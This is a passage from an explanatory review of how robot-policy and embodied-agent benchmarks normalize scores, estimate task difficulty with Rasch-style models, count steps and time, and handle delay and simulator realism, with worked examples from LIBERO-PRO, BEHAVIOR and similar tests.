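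Suppose two invented agents, F and G, each succeed in 35% of their attempts, F with the flower and G at the experiment, and random movements never succeed. The references are the real ones above.

| Reference | F (flower) | G (experiment) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering the arm | 35 ÷ 82 = 0.43 | 35 ÷ 62 = 0.56 | G |
| Script | 35 ÷ 39 = 0.90 | 35 ÷ 47 = 0.74 | F |

Both references are valid. A company that wants to replace remote operators would compare an agent with people, while one that already runs scripts would compare it with the script. But a normalized score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which reference was used and how the people or script carried out the task. For instance, people using their own hands would probably do better than people steering a robot arm.

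The reference can also be a trained policy. *ManiLadder* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks have several levels of difficulty, trains a small imitation-learning policy on each task with the same number of demonstrations and the same training budget. It rates tasks as harder when the policy succeeds less often, and modifies those that turn out too hard or too easy for their level. *ManiLadder* states that this measure of difficulty depends on the policy, and that a different network might give different levels.

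Choosing tasks by one policy's results also biases later comparisons with that policy. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses 62 tasks that π0.5 had completed in at most 40% of attempts, and π0.5 succeeds on them 5.3% of the time. A policy that was equally good overall but had different weaknesses would look much better than π0.5 on these tasks, because nobody had selected them for its failures.

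### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Educational testers face a similar problem when students sit different exams. They often use the Rasch model, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. *Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators* (2023) applies the idea to agents and their training environments. The probability of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

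P is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds of success.

Suppose researchers have tested three invented agents in two kitchens.

| Agent | Tidy kitchen | Cluttered kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | Not tested |
| D | Not tested | 50% |
| E | 73% | 27% |

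The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the tidy kitchen's difficulty to 0. E succeeds in 73% of attempts there, which gives it an ability of 1. It succeeds in 27% of attempts in the cluttered kitchen, so its ability minus that kitchen's difficulty is −1, which makes the difficulty 2. D succeeds in half of its attempts in the cluttered kitchen, so its ability is also 2. C succeeds in 80% of attempts in the tidy kitchen, so its ability is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20), or 1.39. C's raw score is 30 points higher than D's, but according to the model D is the better agent and would succeed in 88% of attempts in the tidy kitchen.

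This conclusion relies entirely on E, the only agent tested in both kitchens. The model assumes that clutter is as hard for D as it was for E. If D's developers trained it in cluttered kitchens, clutter might not lower its score at all. D would then score about 50% in the tidy kitchen too, well below C.

The estimated difficulty can also reflect things that have little to do with the task itself. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which applies the model to AI agents, notes that the estimate may depend on how strict the scoring is, how familiar the task is and whether it is possible at all. An agent's estimated ability may also reflect the quality of its tools.

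*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of this model to 44 robot policies released between December 2022 and October 2026, using 395,092 attempts at 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks (LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo). Twenty-five of the policies had results on at least two benchmarks and so had the same role as agent E. The paper uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 10. One unit in the formula above equals about 174 Elo points.

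The model was tested by hiding all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicting them from its results on the others. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for guessing the average of the other policies. The model ranked pairs of policies with hidden results correctly 71% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. So scores can be adjusted for difficulty on average, and the adjustment is considerably better than none.

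The fitted difficulties also provide a check on the *VLABench* formula. The typical SimplerEnv task is 447 Elo points harder than the typical LIBERO task, so the same policy has about 13 times lower odds of success on it. The formula gets the order right, but its scores of 27.7 and 23.0 make the two look nearly equal in difficulty.

That check is only as reliable as the link between the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had to assume that, on average, a group of reference policies does as well on each benchmark as its general ability predicts. They acknowledge that no data could confirm this.

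Some individual predictions were far off. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA whose developers had fine-tuned it for LIBERO, scored 97% there, compared with a predicted 58%. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, scored 67% on LIBERO, compared with a predicted 92%. Predicting RoboTwin scores from LIBERO scores alone gave larger errors than guessing the average.

For this reason, the model of Yang and colleagues extends the plain Rasch form by giving every policy a separate adjustment for each benchmark, and for each version of a benchmark that has several. RoboTwin 2.0 has a clean version and a version with randomized scenes. Randomizing made every task harder, by a median of 424 Elo points, which would lower a success rate of 50% to 8%. But the loss varied widely between policies. GigaBrain-0.7 lost 421 points less than the reference policies, and FastWAM lost 612 points more. On a task with the median increase in difficulty,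 a 50% success rate would hardly change for GigaBrain-0.7 and would fall to about 0.3% for FastWAM.

Language models that control robots had different strengths and weaknesses from trained policies. The three that Yang and colleagues included did 12 points better than predicted on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, but 7 points worse on tasks requiring precision and 9 points worse on long ones. The researchers say three agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that an open-ended task may be relatively easy for one kind of agent and hard for another.

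Some statistical models can represent a policy that is good at one type of task and bad at another. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) does this by describing each policy and each task with a learned list of numbers instead of a single number. However, this means a task no longer has a single difficulty value that can be used to adjust scores.

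### What LIBERO tests and what LIBERO-PRO changes

The clearest evidence that difficulty depends on the agent comes from altered versions of LIBERO, one of the most widely used tests of VLAs. In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm does tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or a carton of orange juice in a basket. Developers train on 50 human demonstrations of each task and usually test on four suites of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer.

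The test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and rooms, and only barely visible differences in starting positions. This does not meet Batra et al.'s standard for even weak generalization, which requires at least new arrangements.

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts under these conditions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had memorized movements. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, a model told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

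They then built a benchmark that changes one thing at a time:

- Object: the colour, texture or size of objects.
- Position: an object in the task trades places with another one.
- Wording: a paraphrase of the same instruction.
- Task: a different goal in a similar scene.
- Environment: a different background or table.

The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites, leaving out environment changes because several models have no results for them. Zhou and colleagues tested the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The newer results come from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which introduces PatchWAM; *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), which introduces VPP2; *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026); and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

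| Model | Object | Position | Wording | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0% | 97.3% | 0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| PatchWAM | 80.8% | 8.8% | 96.8% | 5.0% |
| VPP2 | Not reported | 42.3% | Not reported | 47.8% |
| RageVLA s1 | 71.8% | 58.5% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Reasoning model | 60.2% | 57.5% | 73.3% | 57.4% |

The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO tasks fell from above 90% to zero when two objects swapped places. The *VLABench* formula would still give the altered tasks a difficulty of 23.0, because it already counts LIBERO as a benchmark with varying layouts.

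New models can have the same weakness. PatchWAM, from September 2026, succeeds in 98.4% of unaltered LIBERO attempts and ranks fourth of 44 in the analysis by Yang and colleagues, who rated it from its RoboTwin results. Yet it does worse than π0.5 when objects move.

The older models' low task scores need correcting. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which doesn't change when the goal does. With the usual software, the robot therefore receives the old instruction while the scorer checks the new goal, so a robot that follows its instruction fails. It is unclear which published results this affected. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation in which π0.5 scored 26% on changed tasks once it received the right instruction. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports 24.8% for the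 same model. The apparent difficulty came partly from a mistake in the test, though 26% is still far below the scores on unaltered tasks.

Some recent systems score higher. *CaPtain* (2026) lists 82.4% over the four suites for Harness VLA, in which Claude Opus 4.7 directs π0.5. It lists 50.0% for a version of π0.5 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Both systems used LIBERO demonstrations or practice scenes from LIBERO-PRO, whereas CaP-Agent0 used neither and scored 18.2% on three suites. The test is closer to a system's training if the system has practised on altered scenes.

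### One change, different difficulties

A single number can describe how much harder a change makes a task only if the change reduces every agent's odds of success by the same factor. The LIBERO-PRO results in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* don't meet this condition. π0.5 succeeded in 86.5% of attempts with altered objects and 26.0% with altered tasks, so its odds of success were about 18 times higher with altered objects. The reasoning model in the same table scored 60.2% and 57.4%, so its odds were only 1.1 times higher. No pair of difficulty numbers, one for altered objects and one for altered tasks, can fit both models.

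Even a change in appearance can make one VLA fail most of the time while barely affecting another. Wu and colleagues report that when the objects in the Goal suite looked different, π0.5 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in only 8.5%, although OpenVLA-OFT scored 97% on unaltered LIBERO tasks.

Singh and Kanjilal measured the effect of moving one object, the one the robot had to pick up, by a known distance. They ran their own policy and π0.5 on the Object suite through the same software, with 200 attempts at each distance.

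| Distance moved along one side of the table | π0.5 | RageVLA s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

π0.5 is ahead on the original tasks and behind at every other distance. A correction based on its results would add about 90 points to a score earned at 28 centimetres, which would put RageVLA s1 at more than 170%.

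The difference comes largely from training. π0.5 was trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, in which each object stands in nearly the same place every time. Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 new demonstrations for RageVLA s1, with the objects and furniture moved and rotated. An object moved by 28 centimetres was therefore far outside π0.5's training data but ordinary in RageVLA s1's. RageVLA s1 also receives a list of object positions from its own perception software, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the list and the training data. The researchers never varied the objects' colours or textures, and RageVLA s1 trails π0.5 by 24 points when objects are altered.

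The results at 35 centimetres also include attempts that could not have succeeded, because in five of the ten tasks the object started beyond the arm's reach. RageVLA s1 succeeded in 83% of the remaining attempts and π0.5 in none. Without a check on reach, a Rasch model would have counted the impossible tasks as very difficult.

Averages over several changes can hide such differences. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* also tests a method for steering π0.5 while it runs. Steering raised success from 26.6% to 37.4% with swapped positions and from 26.0% to 45.9% with altered tasks, but lowered it from 86.5% to 71.9% with altered objects and from 96.4% to 79.9% with reworded instructions. The average across all four barely moved, from 58.9% to 58.8%.

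The average also depends on which changes the designer includes, so knowing that a VLA was "tested on perturbed LIBERO tasks" isn't enough to predict its score. LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of LIBERO, makes seven kinds of change, which *LoopVLA* (2026) lists as layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, according to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), compared with 53% on LIBERO-PRO.

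### Naming what changed

Even if difficulty can't be reduced to one number, researchers can say precisely what they varied. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for this, called STAR-Gen, which classifies changes to a base task such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if the robot's first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. These labels can combine in seven ways, which the taxonomy divides into 22 axes.

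LIBERO-PRO's changes fit into it as follows.

| Change in LIBERO-PRO | Labels | STAR-Gen axis |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or texture of an object in the task | Visual | Visual Task Object |
| Size of an object | Visual and behavioural | Morphed Objects |
| Positions swapped | Visual and behavioural | Object Poses |
| Instruction reworded | Semantic | Language Rephrase |
| Instruction names another object in the scene | Semantic and behavioural | Noun Grounding |
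| Background changed | Visual | Visual Scene |

The behavioural label explains most of the pattern in the older models' scores. OpenVLA and π0 succeed when the original movement still works and fail when it doesn't. Their high scores with reworded instructions are poor evidence that they understand language, because a robot that ignored the instruction would also pass. Gao and colleagues tested openly available VLAs on real robots and found that the models often struggled with semantic changes.

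The table also shows that LIBERO-PRO's "object" category mixes two kinds of change. Replacing a white bowl with a red one requires no new movement, but a larger bowl may need a wider grip. A policy that replays movements could pass with the red bowl and fail with the larger one, and the combined score would not show this difference.

STAR-Gen covers only one change at a time to short tasks, and it has no axis for environments that move on their own, like the kitchen with the swinging fan. It also classifies changes without measuring their size. "Object Poses" includes moving an object by 7 centimetres and moving it by 28, but π0.5 scored 91% at the shorter distance and 10.5% at the longer one. To interpret either score, a reader needs to know the distance and where the object stood in the agent's training data.

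## How should steps, time and computation be counted?

An agent's score also depends on how long it may keep trying. Most benchmarks limit the number of steps in an attempt, and a step is often one action by the agent. "Go to the cupboard" is one action for an agent that chooses named skills, but a robot that controls its own motors needs hundreds of commands for the same trip. The same step limit therefore gives agents with different interfaces very different chances of success.

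### The mug task in steps

In this invented example, the cupboard is 3 metres from the agent, and the counter with the mug is 2 metres from the cupboard. The agent opens the cupboard, fetches the mug, puts it inside and closes the door, covering 7 metres in all. A robot with an arm takes 60 seconds to do this and receives 30 commands per second.

| Interface | One step | Steps for the task | With a limit of 50 steps |
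|---|---|---|---|
| Named skills | "Go to cupboard" | 7 | Could do the task seven times |
| Magic pointer | A 25 cm move, a turn or a "pick" | About 40 | Finishes with about 10 steps to spare |
| Full physics, counting commands | 1/30 of a second of motion | 1,800 | Stops after 1.7 seconds |
| Full physics, counting chunks of 30 commands | One second of motion | 60 | Stops just before the end |

The last two rows describe the same robot making the same movements, so a step limit means little unless the benchmark also defines a step. The limit also affects how many times an agent can retry. In the earlier example, agent B beat agent A under full physics with one or two tries but lost with three, so a longer limit could reverse their ranking.

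Steps can differ in size even within one interface. In the NativeEmbodied benchmark of Peng and colleagues, one step may cross the room or cover a few centimetres. A robot can also fit more motion into each step. For the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues compressed 26 predicted actions into 13 simulator steps, which left their policy more steps for recovering from mistakes (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Faster motion can make a robot less reliable. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that a method for speeding up π0.5 raised its throughput by 28%, while its success rate fell from 96.8% to 95.0%.

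### What a longer limit is worth

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) measured how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains from extra steps. The model first studied each benchmark's training demonstrations, where there were any, and wrote notes and helper programs for itself. It then attempted the tasks within the official step limit. On most benchmarks, it could continue the same attempt until it reached up to ten times that limit.

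On RoboDojo, the longer limit roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9%. On Bench2Dex, a test of robot hands, success more than doubled. The model often detected a failed grasp and tried another approach, and the official limit would have cut these retries short. The gain was modest on a benchmark of long navigation tasks, where the agent tended to lose track of its plan. Extra steps also can't undo some mistakes. In one attempt, the agent knocked over a cup, spilled the liquid and failed with most of its steps unused.

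Other systems produced their published results under the official limits, so the 81.9% does not belong in a ranking with them. A policy that repeats the same failed grasp would probably gain much less from ten times as many steps.

The step limit also did not count the time the model spent thinking. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded in more than 97% of attempts within the official limit, but each attempt took nearly an hour. For tests on real robots, the researchers replaced the step limit with a time limit, usually 60 minutes, because slow attempts tie up staff and wear out hardware.

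### Path length and weighted steps

Distance is a better common unit than steps for agents that move around. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all attempts of Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, and Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shortest route to the goal has length ℓᵢ, and the route the agent took has length pᵢ. Suppose an agent makes three attempts to reach a cupboard 5 metres away. It walks 5 metres and succeeds, walks 10 metres and succeeds, and then fails. The attempts score 1, 0.5 and 0, so its SPL is 0.5 and its success rate is 67%. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary also has an SPL of 0.5, so readers need the success rate too.

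SPL depends on the distance an agent travels, whether it covers each metre in four short moves or a hundred wheel commands, so it can be compared across many navigation interfaces. It is uninformative if the simulator supplies the route, because every success then scores close to 1.

SPL also compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the goal, even when the agent does not know where the goal is. If a mug could be in any of five rooms, even a sensible search may cover 20 metres to find it 5 metres from the start, for a score of 0.25. *StopWatch* (2026) therefore also reports a version that replaces the shortest route with the path of an expert that has to explore.

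The fastest route also depends on the robot's body. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest route is not always the fastest. A robot that steers like a car may be faster on a wide curve, but SPL rewards the shorter path with tight turns. SPL also ignores time spent standing still or turning on the spot.

NativeEmbodied uses a measure based on steps. Its weighted average steps, or WAS, averages the number of steps over all attempts and counts each failure as one more than the step limit T:

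WAS = (steps in all successful attempts + number of failures × (T + 1)) ÷ number of attempts

Lower scores are better. With a limit of 30, a model that always fails scores 31, as Claude 4 Sonnet did on the search task. The score combines success with speed, and the limit determines how much each counts. This weighting affects a comparison in the exploration task, where agents answer questions about a room, such as how many cups are in it.

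| Model | Correct answers | Average steps when correct | WAS, limit of 30 | WAS, if the limit were 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.4% | 11.1 | 20.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 4.7 | 20.3 | 38.1 |

The last column assumes that every attempt goes as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead with the limit Peng and colleagues chose, but o3 would lead with any limit above 32. WAS can therefore rank two agents only when they have the same commands and the same limit, and even then the order may depend on the limit. Reporting the success rate and the average steps separately avoids this problem.

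### Simulated time, energy and computation

Batra and colleagues proposed three further measures of efficiency. Simulated time is the time that passes on the simulator's clock until the agent reports that it has finished. Simulated energy is the physical work the agent does to move objects and its own body. Computation covers the operations and memory the agent's program needs, or how fast it runs compared with real time.

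| Measure | Pointer agent against arm agent | Two arm agents under full physics |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Not comparable, since one "pick" replaces a whole grasp | Comparable if a step means the same for both |
| Distance travelled | Comparable unless the simulator teleports the agent | Comparable |
| Simulated time | Misleading if "pick" takes almost no time | Comparable |
| Simulated energy | Not comparable, since the pointer has no motors | Comparable if the simulator models both bodies equally well |
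| Real time | Comparable on the same computer | Comparable on the same computer |
| Computation | Comparable in the same unit | Comparable in the same unit |

Real time depends heavily on the test machine. In *Faster and Better?* (2026), the same kind of simulated attempt took 86 seconds on one graphics processor and 24 on another. Recording extra video raised these times to 160 and 40 seconds. Operations are a more stable unit, but a team that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't count them. The team can count tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, but a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

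Batra and his co-authors preferred to report these measures separately. Combining them in a formula requires choosing how many joules or operations a second is worth, and users would choose differently. Most agents also have settings that improve one measure but worsen another, so the authors suggested plotting the results for several settings. The GPT-6 Astra study provides the data for such a plot on RoboDojo.

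| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Four hand movements per decision | 11.4% | 0.4 |
| One to four movements, as it chose | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| One movement per decision | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Reviewing π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Reviewing π0.5's movements, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Letting the model choose the number of movements per decision gave more successes for fewer tokens than fixing it at one, so there is no reason to fix it at one. The other four settings are all reasonable choices. The last is by far the most successful, but it used about seven times as many tokens as the setting above it. A company with a fixed budget could not see this tradeoff from a single score.

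### How the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge counts time

The BEHAVIOR Challenge limits both simulated and real time. An attempt may last up to 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations, measured in simulator steps. According to Larchenko and colleagues, the demonstrations contain 211 million frames and last about 1,950 hours, which is 30 steps per simulated second. If the demonstrations of a task average 120 seconds, the robot gets 120 × 1.5 × 30 = 5,400 steps, or 180 simulated seconds.

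The rules for evaluations that run several policy servers in parallel also give each attempt a time limit of one real second per permitted step. In this example the limit is 5,400 seconds, so the agent has 90 minutes of real time for three minutes of simulated action. An agent that uses up its steps keeps credit for the goal conditions it has met, but one that exceeds the time limit scores zero.

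The time the agent takes to choose its first action does not count, up to 600 seconds. This allowance is meant for loading and warming up a model, but it includes any computation in that first query, so a language model could plan for up to ten minutes before its time starts to count. Later steps count as usual.

After that, both the agent's computation and the simulator's count against the time budget. On the organizers' test machine, the simulator ran at about 13.5 steps per second with the official cameras, so an attempt of 5,400 steps would take nearly 7 minutes of simulation and leave about 83 minutes for the agent. Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one graphics processor, each at about 5.5 steps per second, so the same attempt would take about 16 minutes of simulation. A slower computer therefore leaves less time for the agent's computation. When several simulated rooms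 share one simulator, the rules divide its running time equally among them.

Action chunks let a slow agent use all its steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds for each decision. If it decides before every step, its 83 minutes run out after about 250 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated motion. If each decision produces a chunk of 30 commands, the agent needs 180 decisions, or 60 minutes, for all 5,400 steps. Each command in a chunk still counts as a step, and the robot moves for a second at a time without using a new image.

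Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the 100 tasks, and the simulator paused while the model ran. The median attempt took 38 minutes of real time, about 17 times as long as the simulated action. The waiting doesn't affect an entry's rank unless the agent exceeds the budget, because the time measure that breaks ties counts only simulated seconds.

### When the world keeps moving

In most simulators, nothing happens while an agent computes. This makes little difference if the mug is standing on a counter, but a real pan on a hot stove would burn during a 38-minute attempt. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, argue that frozen simulators overestimate slow planners wherever the scene changes. Their remedy is to advance the simulator after each decision by

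frames = seconds of computation × frames per second, rounded up.

At 30 frames per second, a decision that takes 2.5 seconds costs 75 frames.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how such delays affect VLAs. They adapted four LIBERO tasks so that the target moved: a basket to drop a package into, a plate to put a bowl on, a cabinet carrying a bowl to pick up, and a cabinet with a drawer to open. They added delays of up to 250 milliseconds and ran 200 attempts under each condition. When a robot had to stand still during a delay, they extended its step limit by the same amount so that it wouldn't run out of steps because of the wait.

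With nearly still targets, a 200-millisecond delay changed π0.5's success rate by a few percentage points. When the targets moved at 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay reduced its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% for placing the bowl on the plate, and from 86.5% to 74.0% for picking the bowl up. The delay affects placing more because the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 1 centimetre during the delay.

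The ranking of the policies changed with the target's speed. With a delay of 200 milliseconds and a nearly still target, π0.5 did best at both dropping the package and placing the bowl. With faster targets, MolmoAct2 was best at dropping the package and GR00T N1.7 at placing the bowl. Delay may not be the only cause, because the policies also differed in how well they coped with new starting positions. GR00T N1.7 placed the bowl in only 56% of attempts even with a nearly still plate and no delay.

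Delay also reduces performance less if the robot keeps moving while it computes. The table shows success at dropping the package into a basket moving at 10 centimetres per second, with a delay of 200 milliseconds.

| Policy | Robot stops to compute | Robot keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 57.0% | 92.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 30.0% | 32.0% |

A robot that stopped to compute fell behind the moving basket. Whether the robot keeps moving while it computes therefore matters more here than which of the two better policies it uses. π0.5 without pauses beats MolmoAct2 with pauses by 24 points, although MolmoAct2 is ahead when both pause or both keep moving.

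A robot with a delay can outperform one without if it updates its predictions more often. With a delay of 50 milliseconds and a plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second, π0.5 placed the bowl in 70.0% of attempts when it began each new prediction as soon as the previous one finished. With no delay but five commands between predictions, it succeeded in 51.5%.

Wen and colleagues found that delay affects a policy much as a faster target would. They multiply the target's speed by

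λ = 1 + a × (increase in the age of the images ÷ their age without delay) + b × (steps spent waiting ÷ steps spent moving)

and read off the success rate at that speed from tests without delay. The age of an image is the average time between taking it and acting on it, and a and b describe how sensitive one policy is on one task. For π0.5 dropping the package, a is 0.04 and b is 0.59. A delay of 200 milliseconds triples the age of the images, from 2 steps to 6, and adds four steps of waiting for every five of motion. This gives λ = 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 1.55, so a basket moving at 10 centimetres per second is about as hard to hit as one moving at 15.5 without delay. If the robot keeps moving, the last term disappears and λ is only 1.08.

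The formula's predictions were typically off by 5.7 points for π0.5 and 7.8 points for MolmoAct2 at delays not used to fit it. It worked less well for GR00T N1.7, where some fitted values were negative, which would mean that delay helped. Correcting for delay is therefore possible for some policies, but it requires separate measurements for each policy on each task.

Some tests show no effect of delay. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a policy on the two-armed ALOHA robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts with delays of up to 2 seconds. Ten attempts are too few to reveal a small effect, but a 2-second delay would ruin most attempts to hit a moving plate.

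### Which clock for language models?

Language models often take seconds or minutes to respond, so the choice of clock matters more for them. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) classifies benchmarks by whether the world advances only after a response, pauses during computation, or follows real time, a token count or a virtual clock. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these clocks on the same 50 tasks. The tasks are computer games and websites, such as a live auction, so the results show how delay affects the models' decisions but not their control of a robot.

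With the world paused, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. In real time, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. Both drops are far too large to be chance, but the 10-point gap between the models is only five tasks, which is too few to establish which is better under time pressure.

Results measured in real time depend on the provider's computers as well as the model. Tang and colleagues therefore also used a token clock, which advances the world by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates. On this clock, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks with high reasoning effort and 44% with low effort. With the world paused while the model generated tokens, it completed 70% with high effort and 62% with low effort. Choosing the effort setting from paused tests would therefore lead to worse results in a world that keeps moving.

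The choice of clock also changed how different models ranked. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for fast responses, came third of six in real time at high effort but fifth on the token clock. Real time is the better test for choosing a system to deploy, because a fast service is an advantage. The token clock is better for comparing how well models allocate their thinking tokens, although it does not count a small model's faster token production as an advantage.

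Two other studies of language models found similar trade-offs. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of digital assistants, GPT-5 had the best overall score but failed on time-sensitive tasks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that an agent combining quick reactions with longer planning did better under time pressure than agents that used only one.

The GPT-6 Astra study tested simulated robots in a prototype benchmark where the clock kept running while the model chose its actions. Some of the model's observations were out of date before it acted on them. For example, a mug might have rolled off the counter by then. A simulator that waits for the model would not have revealed this problem.

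## Do results at one level of realism predict results at another?

Scores from a simplified test can predict which agent will do better on a real robot, but only if what the test leaves out affects all the agents about equally. A simulator that ignores friction may rank mug-carrying robots correctly if they all grip well, but may misrank them if some drop mugs. Researchers can check whether a simulator's scores are predictive by running the same agents in the simulator and on a real robot, then comparing the scores.

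### The case for realism and the case for leaving things out

Batra and colleagues recommended realistic sensors and actuators partly to prepare agents for real robots and partly because they thought realism would make some comparisons possible. Planning programs often can't be compared because they require different inputs, such as exact object shapes or lists of logical facts. A test that runs from raw sensor readings to physical movement can compare a system built from separate modules with a single neural network, because the test doesn't depend on the internal format of either.

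Fu and colleagues also favoured the harder test for coding agents, because ready-made commands can hide an agent's weaknesses in low-level reasoning.

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It is designed to isolate an agent's ability to revise its plan in response to what it sees. In a realistic simulator, an agent may fail to open a fridge because it chose the wrong step or because it stood too close to the door. The benchmark therefore removes most of the physical work from its 108 household tasks, which run on AI2-THOR. A "find" command places the agent in front of an object, and a "put" command picks a drawer or counter with enough room.

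The tasks are still hard because the first plan is often wrong. An agent told to drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away may plan to start at the coffee machine. It then sees that the mug is dirty and has to wash it first, but other objects block the sink. At each turn the model writes out all the remaining steps, and the simulator carries out only the first. The model then receives images from before and after the action and feedback on whether it worked, but no explanation if it failed.

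The table shows success rates with and without images. In two conditions, the simulator also explained failures, for instance that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it.

| Model | Images | Images and explanations | No images | No images, but explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | Not tested | 36.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | Not tested | 35.2% | Not tested |
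| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | Not tested | 25.0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 35.2% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 36.1% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 41.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.5% |

Tupini and colleagues found that images at least doubled the scores of the seven strongest models. In *EMBODIEDBENCH*, which also has tasks in AI2-THOR with high-level commands, GPT-4o had scored about the same with and without images. A test that uses high-level commands can therefore still measure vision rather than just reading. Tupini and colleagues did this by withholding explanations and by making the right steps depend on visible details, such as whether a mug is dirty.

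The explanations also changed the order of the models. GPT-4o trailed Qwen3-VL by 9 points without them and led by 6 with them, although the commands and images were the same. These gaps are only about ten and six tasks, so chance may have contributed to the change. The top four models are within about eight tasks of each other, too close to rank with confidence, and all four now have successors.

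Removing the robot's body also made it harder to tell when the agent is holding something. AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the image, where it can look as if it is resting on a counter. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over held objects to make the grip clearer. When they removed the hand, all six models they tested did worse, and GLM-4.6V's score fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. A real robot could see its gripper around the object or feel the object through sensors in its fingers, so some failures in the simulator may not happen on a real robot.

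Tupini and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out navigation and grasping makes their test less like real use. They ran every test in the AI2-THOR simulator, so their results can't show whether the model that plans best there would also direct a real robot best.

### Three measures of prediction

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, r. If agent i scores sᵢ in the simulator and Rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and R̄ are the averages over all agents, then

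r = sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ √(sum of (sᵢ − s̄)² × sum of (Rᵢ − R̄)²)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, about 0 if they show no linear trend, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks instead of their scores.

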